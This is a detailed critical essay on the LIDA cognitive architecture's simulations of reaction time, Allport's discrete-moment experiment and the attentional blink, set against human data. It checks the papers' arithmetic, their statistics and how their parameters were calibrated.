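
As an illustration, suppose that a bus leaves every 20 minutes and a passenger turns up without looking at the timetable. The passenger waits at most 20 minutes and on average 10. In the same way, a task that runs every *T* ms makes a randomly timed input wait *T*/2 ms on average and *T* ms at most. If the agent's tasks run on independent schedules, the waits along the path from light to button add up like this:

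| Step | Interval (ms) | Average wait (ms) | Longest wait (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the environment | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Detect the colour | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Form a coalition | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Select an action | 110 | 55 | 110 |
| **Total** | | **180** | **360** |

The sum does not include the no-broadcast trigger because the system broadcasts the green coalition as soon as its activation passes the threshold. The trigger matters only when no coalition passes the threshold.

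An average of 180 ms is 103 ms below 283 ms, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. If the waits are spread evenly over these ranges, the average of 30 trials would rarely differ from 180 ms by more than 25 ms. Some step must therefore take longer than the simple calculation assumes.

If the attention step always takes its full 200 ms, the average reaction time is 10 + 15 + 200 + 55 = 280 ms, 3 ms below the published result. The broadcast would then come 200–250 ms after the light changes, inside the 200–280 ms window that Madl and colleagues say they chose the settings to hit. If the step were randomly timed, the broadcast could come almost immediately. The fixed 200 ms duration is an inference from these numbers, and it is hard to reconcile with the published description of modules that run continuously without waiting for input.

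If it is right, the settings almost completely determine the reaction time. Using the lower estimate for action selection, 60 ms instead of 110 ms, would have brought the average down to 255 ms. Cutting the attention setting to 120 ms would have produced the human figure of 200 ms. Madl and colleagues instead kept the values they had taken from brain research and accepted a poorer match, which is to their credit.

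It also makes the match weak evidence for the theory. A program with these intervals would react in about 280 ms whether or not human cognition involves a broadcast. Madl and colleagues acknowledge that consistent results at these settings do not prove the cycle hypothesis or their timings, and present the calibration as a prerequisite for more complex agents.

Because the agent selects an action only every 110 ms, each reaction time depends on when in that interval the broadcast arrives. If an experimenter shifted the time of the light change in small steps, reaction times should rise and fall with a period of 110 ms, or about nine times a second. *Robust evidence for theta-band rhythmicity in behavior across two dense-sampling datasets* reports theta rhythms in human performance, following up an experiment in which a target appeared at varying delays after a cue. This supports the general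 idea that cognition runs in cycles, but theta is slower than the predicted rhythm, and a rhythm alone does not show what happens within each cycle.

### Anticipation

Madl and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 283 and 200 ms to anticipation, which LIDA had no mechanism for. When a person is waiting for a light, parietal and premotor brain areas that help control action become active before it appears, so less processing remains once it does.

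Anticipation is a plausible explanation, but preparing the action in advance probably cannot explain the whole gap. Selecting an action takes the agent only about 55 ms on average, so removing that wait would lower its average reaction time to 228 ms. To reach 200 ms, let alone 170 ms, expectation would also have to speed up the steps before the broadcast, for example by making the attention codelet for green run sooner.

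Experimenters could test whether anticipation explains the gap by varying how predictable the light is. If it does, people who cannot tell when the light will change should slow to about 300 ms, the agent's average plus 20 ms for the nerve signal. Including some trials on which the light stays red would reveal guessing. If the 200 ms figure came from people who already faced unpredictable delays, anticipation explains less of the gap.

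The LIDA group could run a matching test on the software by adding a mechanism for expectation, leaving the five settings unchanged, and checking whether the agent's reaction time falls to about 200 ms for predictable signals but stays near 280 ms for unpredictable ones.

Brain recordings might show which step gets shorter. *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram* notes that researchers are still unsure of the sequence of steps between a stimulus and a response. It describes a method that divides the EEG from individual trials into a series of events without assuming how many there are. A method like this can time several stages within the same trial, whereas Madl and colleagues had to add up times from different experiments.

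### Reacting before the broadcast

The order of events is a bigger problem than the agent's speed. The agent can choose to press only after the broadcast, which is estimated to start at 200–280 ms, but people have usually chosen by 170–200 ms.

The broadcast might start earlier than estimated. If action selection takes at least 60 ms, the broadcast would have to begin 110–140 ms after the light changes to leave enough time. None of the experiments that Madl and colleagues used places the broadcast that early. That timing would fit theories that place conscious vision in the visual cortex, but those theories do not require a global broadcast.

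Alternatively, fast reactions may not depend on the broadcast. Experiments with masked stimuli partly support this. In metacontrast, a common kind of masking, a second shape beside or around a brief target keeps people from seeing the target. According to *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*, this works best when the mask appears about 20–80 ms after the target, so signals from the target start before those from the mask. Stimuli that people don't see can still affect their behaviour. *What determines the direction of subliminal priming* describes experiments in which a fully masked stimulus, called a prime, influenced how people detected, recognised or categorised a later target.

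However, the unseen prime in these experiments only influences the response. The later target, which people can see, starts it. LIDA could explain some priming without a bypass, because an unseen prime might leave its node in Perceptual Associative Memory partly active, and a related target would then cross the threshold sooner.

Other evidence suggests that awareness matters even for simple reactions. People usually respond faster to two targets than to one. *Conscious awareness modulates processing speed in the redundant signal effect* reports three experiments in which one of the two targets was masked. The masked target sped up reactions only when people reported some awareness of it. Otherwise, it mostly gave no benefit or slowed them down, although the slowing was not statistically significant in every experiment. This is not conclusive either, since a target that people see more clearly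 probably also produces a stronger signal in the brain, which could itself speed up the response. A more direct test would have people press a button in response to a masked light, keep the light and mask the same on every trial, and compare reaction times when people saw the light with those when they did not.

LIDA's design includes alarms and automatised actions, which skip the broadcast. Kronsted, Kugele and colleagues (2022), in *Embodied Intelligence*, added a module that selects automatised actions, several at once if necessary, while ordinary action selection continues. In their account, sensory information that never becomes conscious can also adjust movements in progress. They presented the module as a design and left coding and testing for later. Pressing a button in response to a harmless light hardly calls for an alarm, but with enough practice it might count as an automatised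 action.

The most natural explanation is that, after hearing the instructions, a person consciously decides to press when the light turns green. The broadcast behind that decision happens then, perhaps minutes before the light changes. The light only has to trigger the prepared movement, which bypasses the need for a new broadcast.

This explanation is compatible with global workspace theory, but it calls LIDA's timing into question. If it is right, people do not select their press after the broadcast, as the reaction time agent does on every trial. The 60 ms lower limit for action selection would also be unjustified, because subtracting a broadcast time from Bauer's reaction times makes sense only if the broadcast comes before the choice. A task with two possible responses would be better for calibration, since people take long enough over it for both a broadcast and a selection.

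### An attempt to measure the cycle in people

The mismatch between the agent and human subjects helped prompt an experiment at the Technical University of Sofia, which Ukov, Tsochev and Yoshinov (2025) describe in *A Monitoring System for Measuring the Cognitive Cycle*. People clicked a mouse when a red button on a dark screen turned green. The button vanished after each click and came back after a pause. A round was ten correct clicks, and each session had a round, a short clicking game and another round.

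The software varied the delay before the button turned green, using multiples of the person's last measured cycle. Someone with a 300 ms cycle would see the red button for 0.3 to 2.7 seconds.

Ukov and colleagues defined the cycle as the time from the green signal to the release of the mouse button, minus 20 ms for the nerve signal. They did so because they hold that a brief voluntary movement happens within one cycle. LIDA's cycle ends when the agent selects an action, so the time a person holds the button down would not count.

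Fourteen people took part at home over five days. Eight did the continuous task and 11 did an ordinary reaction test on a website, including five who did both. The continuous task gave two average cycle lengths per person, and four of the 16 (25%) fell within LIDA's range of 260–390 ms. On the website test, only one of the 11 people had reaction times in the range. Most of the other website times were too short, while most of the other cycle lengths were too long. Times to the press alone fitted the range better than times to the release.

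Ukov and colleagues extended the five-day trend and predicted that the measured cycles would enter LIDA's range on the sixth or seventh day. They take this as a sign that the method can measure the upper limit of the cycle. But if practice keeps shortening the times, the task is measuring an improving skill, and the times would eventually fall below the range on the same trend.

The measurements were also coarse, because the program ran at 60 frames a second, or one frame every 16.7 ms. Ukov and colleagues noticed that certain intervals between pressing and releasing the button, such as 33, 49, 66 and 116 ms, often recurred, and suggested that this might mean the person was relaxed and concentrating. Each of these values is within about a millisecond of a whole number of frames, so the repetition probably comes from the software.

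One participant took an average of 188 ms to press the button on the fifth day, which is too fast for an action selected after a broadcast at 200 ms. Ukov and colleagues suggest that LIDA's range may need to be wider. Guessing could have lowered some of the averages, because the program rejected clicks before the signal but not clicks implausibly soon after it. A different participant once clicked 50 ms after the button turned green.

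None of this tests LIDA's estimate directly. Any task that people complete in about a third of a second will produce times between 260 and 390 ms, whatever happens in the brain. Ukov and colleagues did not record brain activity, which might have shown when a broadcast occurred. *Exploring Metacognitive Experiences by Simulating Internal Decisions of Information Access* (2025), a follow-up from the same department, nevertheless treats the experiment as a measurement of the cognitive cycle and builds a simulation on it, while acknowledging that its definition of the cycle differs from LIDA's.

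Comparing the two tasks is more informative. All five people who did both were faster on the website test, where the delay before the signal varied only slightly, so the change was easier to predict. The anticipation explanation implies this result, although differences between the two programs, such as how quickly each registered a click, may account for part of the effect.

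## The Allport agent: does experience come in separate moments?

LIDA broadcasts one content at a time, with a pause between broadcasts. If each broadcast is a conscious moment, consciousness is a series of separate moments, even though it feels continuous. Allport's 1968 experiment seemed to show that human consciousness does not work like this. Madl and colleagues built their second agent to repeat the experiment and show that its result does not rule out LIDA's version of the idea.

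### Three views of a conscious moment

Stroud proposed the discrete moment hypothesis in 1955. In his view, the mind collects whatever arrives during a short interval, presents it all as a single moment, and then starts collecting again. Everything within a moment seems simultaneous because the mind does not record the order in which it arrived. Moments do not overlap, so each percept belongs to only one. Supporters usually assume a moment lasts about 100 ms.

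The travelling moment hypothesis also uses a short interval, but the interval slides continuously, like the view from a train window, where new scenery enters at one edge as old scenery leaves at the other. Stroud's moments are separate, and each starts exactly when the last one ends.

LIDA falls between these two views. Its conscious episodes are discrete, with short gaps without conscious content between them, but a percept from one episode can appear again in the next. How long it keeps reappearing depends on how long ago the agent perceived it and on attention, since important contents persist longer. Madl and colleagues compare this to an old cathode-ray television, which draws separate frames on a screen that still glows faintly from the previous one.

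LIDA therefore drops Stroud's assumption that moments never share contents. His assumption about order isn't necessary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)* cites Allport's remark that a brain could process its input in separate chunks and still keep track of the order within each chunk.

### Allport's experiment

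Twelve people each watched a single horizontal line on an oscilloscope screen. The line jumped upward through 12 positions, and the screen then stayed blank for as long as the 12 positions had taken before the line started again at the bottom. The cycle time is the time for all 12 positions plus the blank, so a shorter cycle time means a faster line.

Each person controlled the speed. With a long cycle time, people saw one line jumping from place to place. As the cycle time got shorter, they saw several lines moving together, and eventually a stationary set of 12 lines flickering in unison. They had to find the cycle time at which movement disappeared, speeding up a slow line in some trials and slowing down a very fast one in others. In another version of the display, the 12 positions filled the whole screen and the line returned to the bottom immediately, with no blank.

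Suppose that a moment lasts *M* milliseconds. For the version with the blank, the two older hypotheses predict roughly the following:

| Cycle time | Stroud's discrete moments | Travelling moment |
|---|---|---|
| *M* or less | Every moment contains all 12 lines, so nothing moves | The window always contains all 12 lines, so nothing moves |
| Between *M* and 2*M* | Different moments contain different lines, so people see movement | Lines enter and leave the window, so people see movement |
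| Exactly 2*M* | One moment contains all 12 lines and the next contains none, so people see flicker without movement | Lines enter and leave the window, so people see movement |
| More than 2*M* | People see movement | People see movement |

If Stroud is right, someone who speeds up a slow line should stop at a cycle time of 2*M*, where movement first disappears. Someone who slows down a fast line should see no movement until the cycle time passes *M*. Madl and colleagues call the longer threshold S and the shorter one S/2. If the moment travels, both procedures give the same threshold, *M*.

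Madl and colleagues swap the explanations of the two thresholds. They write that a whole cycle fits into one moment at S, and that full and empty moments alternate at S/2. But a moment long enough to hold one cycle at S would hold two at S/2, so every moment would contain all the lines and none would be empty. Switching the explanations fixes this and keeps the predicted ratio at two to one.

The prediction has another weakness. Full and empty moments alternate only if a moment happens to begin as the line starts from the bottom. Otherwise, one moment might contain the upper nine lines and the next the lower three, which could easily look like movement. A person speeding up the line might then pass 2*M* without noticing anything special and stop at *M*, as the travelling hypothesis predicts.

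Madl and colleagues give these averages for Allport's subjects, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Display | Decreasing cycle time (line speeds up) | Increasing cycle time (line slows down) |
|---|---|---|
| Half screen, with blank | 95.5 ms (16.0) | 81.4 ms (14.6) |
| Full screen, no blank | 86.2 ms (12.5) | 70.7 ms (8.1) |

For the half screen, Stroud's hypothesis predicts that the first figure will be twice the second, but it is only 1.17 times as large. The full screen provides a further check because it has no blank, and therefore no second threshold. At a cycle time of 2*M*, its lower six lines would alternate with its upper six. The difference between speeding up and slowing down should therefore be much larger for the half screen, but it is slightly smaller, at 14.1 ms against 15.5 ms. This is good evidence against the strict version of Stroud's hypothesis, as long as people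 would have noticed the longer threshold.

Madl and colleagues call the difference between speeding up and slowing down "not significant" but report no test. A standard t-test on their figures, treating the two conditions as separate groups of people, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the half screen and 0.002 for the full screen, both below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Since the same 12 people took part in every condition, a better test would compare each person's two thresholds. This would probably show the difference more clearly, because someone with a high threshold in one condition is likely to have a high one in the other. Madl and colleagues don't say whether Allport made this comparison.

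Slow reactions cannot explain the difference. Someone who reacts late overshoots, which would lower the threshold when speeding up and raise it when slowing down, but the opposite happened. People may instead have stopped early, reporting the expected change slightly before it was complete.

### How the agent did the task

The agent's display is a list of 12 lines, each either on or off. Each line has its own feature detector and its own node in Perceptual Associative Memory. The builders wrote two schemes by hand. One presses a "no movement" button when several broadcasts in a row each contain all 12 lines, and the other presses a "movement" button when one or more lines seem to move. The program that runs the display, rather than the agent, controls the line's speed by gradually changing the cycle time.

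| Display | Decreasing cycle time (line speeds up) | Increasing cycle time (line slows down) |
|---|---|---|
| Half screen, with blank | 96 ms | 96 ms |
| Full screen, no blank | 84 ms | 84 ms |

The agent has one threshold for each display, and the full-screen threshold is lower, as it is in people. The agent's thresholds are within about 2 ms of both human averages in the decreasing condition. In the increasing condition, they are above the human averages by 14.6 ms for the half screen and 13.3 ms for the full screen.

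The agent matches human timing well in one of Allport's two conditions but not in the increasing condition, where its thresholds are more than three standard errors from the human averages. Madl and colleagues call the agent's timing comparable to human performance despite the large standard deviations in Allport's data. Those standard deviations describe how much individuals differ from one another, and the average of 12 people is much less uncertain.

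It was also unlikely to show the human difference between conditions. If people stop early because they expect a change, an agent that only reports whether lines are moving at the current speed would not stop early for that reason.

### Where the agent's thresholds come from

The available step sizes may also have limited the agent's values. With the blank, a cycle has 12 positions and a pause of the same length, or 24 equal steps. If each step lasts a whole number of LIDA's one-millisecond ticks, the cycle time must be a multiple of 24, such as 72, 96 or 120 ms. Without the blank there are only 12 steps, so the options include 72, 84 and 96 ms. The agent's results fit this pattern, with 4 ms per step for the half screen and 7 ms for the full screen.

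The scale was too coarse for the agent to reproduce the human difference of 14.1 ms for the half screen, because the smallest possible difference was 24 ms. The agent could have shown a difference of 12 ms for the full screen, but it did not. The close match between 96 and 95.5 ms is also less impressive if the nearest alternatives were 72 and 120 ms. A result of 96 ms would then mean only that the agent's real threshold was between 96 and 120 ms.

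Neither the paper nor Madl's thesis identifies the parameter that sets the threshold. The 200 ms interval between runs of the attention codelets cannot explain it alone, since non-overlapping moments of that length would give half-screen thresholds of 200 and 400 ms. The threshold more likely depends on how long a line remains available for broadcast after it disappears from the screen. If each line remains available until it reappears, every broadcast contains all 12. In the half-screen display, each line is off for 23 of the 24 steps, so a threshold of 96 ms requires it to remain available for at least 92 ms after it disappears.

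How long a percept persists in LIDA depends partly on decay rates, which the builders can adjust. If they chose a decay rate to fit Allport's data, the size of the threshold is no evidence for the model. Even if they didn't, the threshold would measure how long a percept lasts, not how long a broadcast or a cognitive cycle takes. Madl nevertheless concludes from this agent that functional consciousness has very similar time boundaries in LIDA agents and in people.

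A single persistence time also fails to explain why the agent's threshold is lower for the full screen. The full-screen display has no blank, so each line is off for 11 of the 12 steps. That is a slightly smaller share of the cycle than in the half-screen display, so the threshold should be at least as high. A persistence of 92 ms would give a full-screen threshold of about 100 ms, or 96 ms after rounding down to a whole number of ticks per step, but the agent's threshold was 84 ms. Something else must have differed between the two displays, and neither publication says what.

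The feature detectors may also miss some of the lines. According to Madl, this agent uses the same parameter set as the reaction time agent, whose detectors run every 30 ms. At a cycle time of 96 ms, the line spends 4 ms in each position. If all the detectors run together and Sensory Memory holds only what is on the screen at that instant, the checks fall at 16 different points in the cycle, spaced 6 ms apart. Eight of these points fall while the line is visible, each in a different position, so the agent detects eight lines and never the other four.

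Such an agent could not report all 12 lines at 96 ms, so either Sensory Memory must have held lines after they disappeared, or the detectors must have run on different schedules or at different intervals. The builders also had to choose a new interval for reading the environment. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much of the result follows from the timing they had already fixed.

### Whether the result favours LIDA over a travelling moment

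The travelling moment hypothesis and LIDA both predict a single threshold for each display, so the agent's success gives no reason to prefer LIDA. It does support the more modest claim that discrete broadcasts are compatible with Allport's result. Showing this was the first of the three goals that Madl and colleagues set for the agent. Their second goal was to strengthen the claim that LIDA's broadcast mechanism models human functional consciousness, which would require a result that other explanations do not predict.

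One such explanation doesn't require conscious moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a 1 ms flash can remain visible for 100–400 ms, depending on the type of flash and how well the eye has adapted to the light. At a cycle time below 100 ms, each of Allport's lines would return before its image had faded. People might notice the fading as movement shortly before a line disappeared completely, which would put their thresholds a little below the full duration of the image. LIDA's persisting percepts play much the same role, so the part of the model that explains the result may have little to do with the global workspace.

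The three views make different predictions just above the threshold, and the differences are easiest to see with the full screen. When the cycle time is slightly longer than a moment, each moment misses a few lines, leaving a gap in the array. If the moment travels, the missing lines are the ones just ahead of the moving line, so the gap moves upward with it. If Stroud is right, each moment starts with the lines that the previous one missed, so the gap shifts downward.

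In LIDA, the direction would depend on the speed. Suppose broadcasts occur every 200 ms and lines persist for slightly less than one cycle. At a cycle time of 98 ms, the line completes two cycles plus 4 ms between broadcasts, so the gap drifts slowly upward. At 105 ms, the line is 10 ms short of two cycles, so the gap drifts downward. Wheels in films can seem to turn backwards for the same reason. Comparing what people and the agent report at a range of speeds would test LIDA's discreteness much better than finding a single threshold.

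### The current dispute over discrete perception

Other evidence counts against Stroud's strict version. If moments lasted 100 ms and erased the order of events within them, people could tell which of two events 30 ms apart came first only when the boundary between two moments fell between them, or about 30% of the time. Yet 30 ms is roughly the separation at which people begin to perceive a clear order, whether they see, hear or feel the events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes experiments by Efron, who tested whether experienced durations come only in multiples of some minimum. Efron found that all stimuli of about 120–130 ms or less produced the same minimum experienced duration, but above that minimum, experienced duration increased smoothly. In LIDA, a percept can last for several broadcasts, so Efron's result is a problem for the model only if experienced duration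 depends on the number of broadcasts.

Some recent theories still assume that experience is discrete. Gillon (2025), in *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds*, proposes that consciousness is a sequence of separate packets of integrated information. Others cite perceptual cycles, which are regular rises and falls in how the brain samples its input, as evidence for discreteness. *Consciousness Without Content* describes research suggesting that attention samples the world about seven or eight times a second, or once every 125–143 ms. This rate is slightly faster than the theta waves that LIDA associates with conscious moments.

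Defenders of continuous perception reply that the same evidence fits their models. Attention could make perception better and worse in a regular rhythm without dividing experience into moments, just as a lamp can brighten and dim seven times a second without ever going dark. *Consciousness Without Content* also warns against confusing how long a stimulus must last to be perceived with how long the experience lasts. That caution applies to Allport's thresholds too, since they are measurements of the display.

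Motion illusions provide a more specific argument. In the flash-lag effect, a moving object seems to be ahead of a stationary flash that is level with it. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions* (2018) explains this with discrete moments of 100–150 ms, each of which registers a moving object only in its final position. A flash occurs on average halfway through a moment, so the object keeps moving for another 50–75 ms before the moment ends. The model fits several illusions with only one adjustable number, which is fairly impressive. But it is hard to reconcile with Allport's display, where people saw 12 lines at once. If each moment kept only the final position, they would have seen one line at a time, so the model would have to treat a rapidly jumping line as 12 separate objects.

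*Time Slices* describes a spectrum of theories from fully discrete to fully continuous. In *Building perception block by block*, Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) propose an intermediate theory in which the brain integrates information continuously and unconsciously, and a conscious percept then appears at a particular time. Estimates of the integration time range from about 100 to 500 ms.

This model's main attraction is that it can explain how later events change the experience of earlier ones. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (2023) gives the example of the colour phi phenomenon. Two discs of different colours flash one after the other in different places, and people see a single disc that moves and changes colour on the way. Before the second disc appears, the brain has no information about where the movement will end or what the new colour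 will be. If nothing becomes conscious until after the second flash, the brain can work out the whole sequence first and then produce a single percept of it.

Fekete and colleagues defend continuous perception based on sliding windows, much like Allport's travelling moment. Doerig and colleagues reply that simple sliding windows cannot explain apparent motion. The case against continuity in general is weaker, because a continuous experience that always ran a few hundred milliseconds behind events would also give the brain time to fill in the movement. Such a theory would need to explain what happens during the delay, so it would have an unconscious stage much like the one in the two-stage model. The disagreement would then be about whether the results of that stage become conscious all at once or in a steady flow.

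LIDA also has an unconscious stage before each broadcast, which could explain colour phi if both discs reached the Workspace before LIDA broadcast the first. Given LIDA's estimated timings for perception and the broadcast, the second disc would have to appear within about 100–200 ms of the first. With a longer interval, LIDA should normally broadcast the first disc alone, and people should see it standing still before it moves. Integration lasting up to 500 ms would not fit in one LIDA cycle.

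Processing could also be discrete without experience being discrete. *Time consciousness* (2021) argues that the brain works in brief unconscious units, some only about 125 ms long, while the experienced moment is continuous and spans a few seconds. If so, LIDA's cycles could be real units of processing, but its claim that each broadcast is a separate conscious moment would be false. The Allport agent could not reveal this error, because its answers depend only on which lines its broadcasts contain.

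## The attentional blink agent

The attentional blink agent depends on competition for consciousness, a central part of global workspace theory that neither of the first two agents tested. Targets and distractors reach the agent in quick succession, and it can report a target only if the coalition containing that target wins.

### What the attentional blink is

In a typical experiment, people watch a stream of digits with two letters among them, shown in the same spot at about ten characters a second, then report the letters. They nearly always get the first one. If the second appears 200–500 ms after the first, they often miss it. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. If the second letter appears immediately after the first, at lag 1, people usually report both. This "lag-1 sparing" rules out the simplest explanation, that the brain needs a few hundred milliseconds to recover from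 one target before it can take in another.

The blink is useful for studying conscious access because people look at the same stimulus on every trial but report it only on some. In the studies that Madl and Franklin reviewed, brain activity was normal for at least the first 150 ms after a missed target. Marois and colleagues found that a brain area involved in recognising scenes responded even to scenes people failed to report. But the N2pc, an EEG response at about 200 ms that researchers associate with directing attention to a target, weakens during the blink. The P3, a response they associate with storing something in working memory, is absent when people miss the second target. The brain therefore seems to recognise the target and then lose it, as LIDA's account requires.

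The evidence is less clear for pictures. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* reports that the blink suppresses the N400, a brain response related to meaning. If so, the brain may process the meaning of a missed picture less fully than LIDA implies by placing the picture's node in the Workspace.

People report what they saw after the stream has ended, so someone who fails to report the second target may have been briefly conscious of it and then failed to store it. Bowman and Wyble (2007), in *The Simultaneous Type, Serial Token Model of Temporal Attention and Working Memory*, treat the blink mainly as a limit on getting items into working memory, and say only that conscious perception probably plays a role in that process. Madl and Franklin describe the blink as a failure to perceive the second target consciously, which is a stronger claim than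 participants' reports alone support.

### The experiment on people

The human data come from *Picture Detection in RSVP* (Potter, Wyble and colleagues, 2010), which used rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) to test whether people identify a pictured object within about 100 ms or first detect features typical of a category, such as claws or fur. Evans and Treisman had proposed that people detect features first, and that a slower stage then assembles them into objects, one at a time. On that view, people should do badly on a second target at lag 1, because the slower stage would still be processing the first.

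Twenty-four people did 72 trials each. Each trial showed the name of a category, such as "vehicle" or "fruit", and then eight colour photographs for 107 ms each. Two photographs, the targets, showed objects from the category, and the other six were distractors. The first target was the second or third photograph, and the second target followed 107, 213 or 427 ms later (lag 1, 2 or 4). People then typed the specific names of the two objects, such as "boat" rather than "vehicle", and Potter and colleagues ignored the order when scoring.

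| Lag | Time between targets (ms) | People reported the first target | They reported the second, having reported the first | They reported the second, having missed the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 74% | 72% | 86% |
| 2 | 213 | 84% | 52% | 72% |
| 4 | 427 | 84% | 78% | 58% |

The fourth column shows the blink, with a sharp drop at lag 2 and a recovery by lag 4. The good performance at lag 1 counts against Evans and Treisman. The last column is less reliable because it includes only about four to six trials per person at each lag, but its figure for lag 2 suggests that people miss the second target because they are processing the first.

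Although the second target is spared at lag 1, people reported the first target less often there than at the other lags, which Potter and colleagues attribute to competition between the two targets. Multiplying the third and fourth columns gives a rough estimate of how often people reported both targets: 53% of trials at lag 1, 44% at lag 2 and 66% at lag 4. By this measure, performance at lag 1 is closer to the blink than to full recovery.

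### The agent's version

The agent also sees eight pictures at 107 ms each, with the second target at the same three lags. The targets are cars and airplanes, and the distractors are all faces, which Madl and Franklin chose because they are easy to tell from vehicles. People had a harder task, because their target category changed from trial to trial among 29 possibilities and their distractors mixed objects and scenes.

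Unlike the earlier agents, this one works from images. A computer-vision algorithm called SURF (Speeded Up Robust Features) finds distinctive blob-like points in a picture and describes the area around each point with 64 numbers. Madl trained the system on 100 pictures each of airplanes, cars and faces. Training created a feature detector for each point, weighted according to how many of the category's pictures contained that point. When a new picture arrives, every detector that finds its point passes activation to the airplane, car or face node, and the agent recognises the object whose node is most active.

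On the remaining pictures in the database, the system recognised 88.8% of the airplanes, 84.0% of the cars and 87.1% of the faces. Madl does not claim that brains extract features in this way. Because the agent fails to recognise about one vehicle in seven, it will miss some targets in the blink task for reasons unrelated to attention.

The agent also reports its targets differently from the human participants, who had to remember both objects until the stream ended. It presses a button when it broadcasts a target, so it never has to store one for later. Several theories attribute the human blink to that storage step. The buttons stand for airplane, car and distractor in the thesis, but for first target, second target and distractor in the paper.

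### A rise and a dip in attention

Two attention codelets implement the task instructions. One looks for vehicles, which are the targets, and the other looks for distractors. Each bundles what it finds into a coalition, whose activation depends partly on the codelet's base-level activation. Madl gave the target codelet a much higher base level than the distractor codelet so that targets normally win.

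This agent adds random noise, which represents unrelated brain activity, and a modulation that raises or lowers the activation of every new coalition over time. The modulation imitates the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that releases norepinephrine (noradrenaline) across much of the cortex. Norepinephrine makes other neurons more responsive. *Effects of clonidine and scopolamine on multiple target detection* describes the theory behind the modulation, in which a short burst of locus coeruleus activity after an important stimulus acts as a filter in time, helping the brain process whatever is present at that moment.

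The shape of the modulation comes from recordings that Aston-Jones and Cohen published of a single, typical locus coeruleus neuron in a monkey, covering 100 repetitions of events in a signal-detection task. After a target, the neuron fired in a burst and then went quiet, because the locus coeruleus inhibits itself. Distractors hardly changed its firing. When the monkey was less focused on the task, the neuron fired more between targets but its bursts were much smaller.

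Madl and Franklin interpolated a curve through these data and used it to set the modulation. When the agent processes a target, the modulation rises, then falls to a low level after about 200 ms and returns to its starting level by lag 4. The recordings determine the timing of the curve, but not how strongly a given change in a neuron's firing should affect a coalition in a program, so Madl and Franklin had to choose that strength themselves.

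### Lags 1, 2 and 4, step by step

At lag 1, the second vehicle appears 107 ms after the first, while the modulation is still high. The target codelet puts both vehicles into the same coalition. That coalition beats any distractors, and the agent can report both targets from one broadcast.

At lag 2, a face comes between the two vehicles:

| Time after the first target (ms) | Picture | Modulation | Effect in the Global Workspace |
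|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vehicle | About to rise | A target coalition forms and wins the first competition |
| 107 | Face | High | A distractor coalition forms with a high activation |
| 213 | Vehicle | Low | A weak new target coalition forms |
| 320 | Face | Low, perhaps recovering | The face joins the existing distractor coalition, which wins the second competition |

The second vehicle can't join the first one's coalition, which belongs to the previous cognitive cycle, so it has to start a new coalition during the dip. The distractor coalition has an advantage because it formed when the modulation was high and keeps some of that activation, and because the modulation may have begun to recover by the time the second face arrives. The agent then broadcasts the faces and misses the second vehicle, despite having recognised it.

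This explanation assumes that a losing coalition survives into the next competition. Otherwise, the first face would give the second no head start.

By lag 4, at 427 ms, the modulation is back at its starting level and the target codelet's higher base level again determines the outcome. Madl also describes lag 3, where the modulation has partly recovered and the noise determines whether the target or the distractors win. Potter and colleagues did not test that lag, so there was no human result to compare it with.

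### The published result

Madl and Franklin graph the agent's accuracy at three lags beside the human data. In both graphs, accuracy drops at lag 2 and recovers at lag 4. They give no measure of fit, such as a correlation or an average error, and do not state the agent's percentages in the text, so a reader can only compare the two curves by eye. They also do not state how many streams the agent watched.

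Madl and Franklin write that the agent uses the same parameters as the earlier ones except for the added modulation. The agent must still have some new settings, such as the size of the noise and the base levels of its two codelets. These affect how often the second target loses at lag 2. Without noise, the same stream would give the same winner every time, whereas people reported the second target on about half the trials. Madl and Franklin do not explain how they chose the amount of noise.

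The graph shows only how often the agent reported the second target after reporting the first. It does not show how often the agent missed the first target, which people do more often at lag 1. LIDA's account does not predict this increase. The two targets share a coalition instead of competing, so the agent should normally report both or neither. A graph of first-target accuracy would have shown whether the agent differs from people on this point.

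### The effects that the model explains only in words

The simulation covers the basic blink and, through its result at lag 1, lag-1 sparing. Madl and Franklin list eight known effects in all, and Madl's thesis lists ten. For every listed effect except lag-1 sparing, they describe how LIDA would produce it but do not run the experiment.

| Change to the task | What people do | LIDA's explanation |
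|---|---|---|
| Several targets in a row | They can report as many as four | All the targets join one coalition |
| A distractor follows the second target | They often report the distractor instead | The distractor coalition wins |
| They must report every item | They show little or no blink | Every item counts as a target and joins one coalition |
| The second target is vivid or emotionally arousing | They miss it less often | Its coalition has a higher activation |
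| Music, flickering dots or thoughts of a holiday distract them | They show a smaller blink | A less focused mind has a smaller dip |
| Two targets appear next to each other | They often confuse the order | A coalition does not record order |
| No distractor follows the first target | They show a smaller blink, but still a blink | The dip and the later distractor remain |
| Distractors resemble the targets (thesis only) | They show a larger blink | The target codelets also strengthen similar distractors |
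| A distractor that resembles a target precedes the second target (thesis only) | They show a smaller blink | The distractor sets off a new rise in the modulation |

Some of these explanations follow directly from the mechanism. If a distractor coalition wins, the agent should report a distractor, as people often do. Others depend on parts of LIDA that did not exist in code. The explanation for emotional targets requires a node that represents the emotion, but the framework had no emotions. For confused order, Madl and Franklin acknowledge that they had not built a mechanism for guessing which target came first.

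The explanation of why distraction reduces the blink comes from the monkey whose attention wandered, but the agent cannot be more or less focused. The effect may also be hard to reproduce. In *Too much control can hurt*, Taatgen, Juvina and colleagues (2009) tried and failed to reduce the blink with a moving star field in the background, and they note that music has not reduced it consistently either.

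Two of the explanations conflict with the rest of the account. A distractor that resembles a target is supposed to trigger a fresh rise in the modulation when it appears during the dip. But the locus coeruleus is quiet then because it has just fired, and Madl compares this period to a refractory one, when a neuron can't readily fire again. If such a distractor could restart the modulation so easily, the dip would be a poor explanation for the blink.

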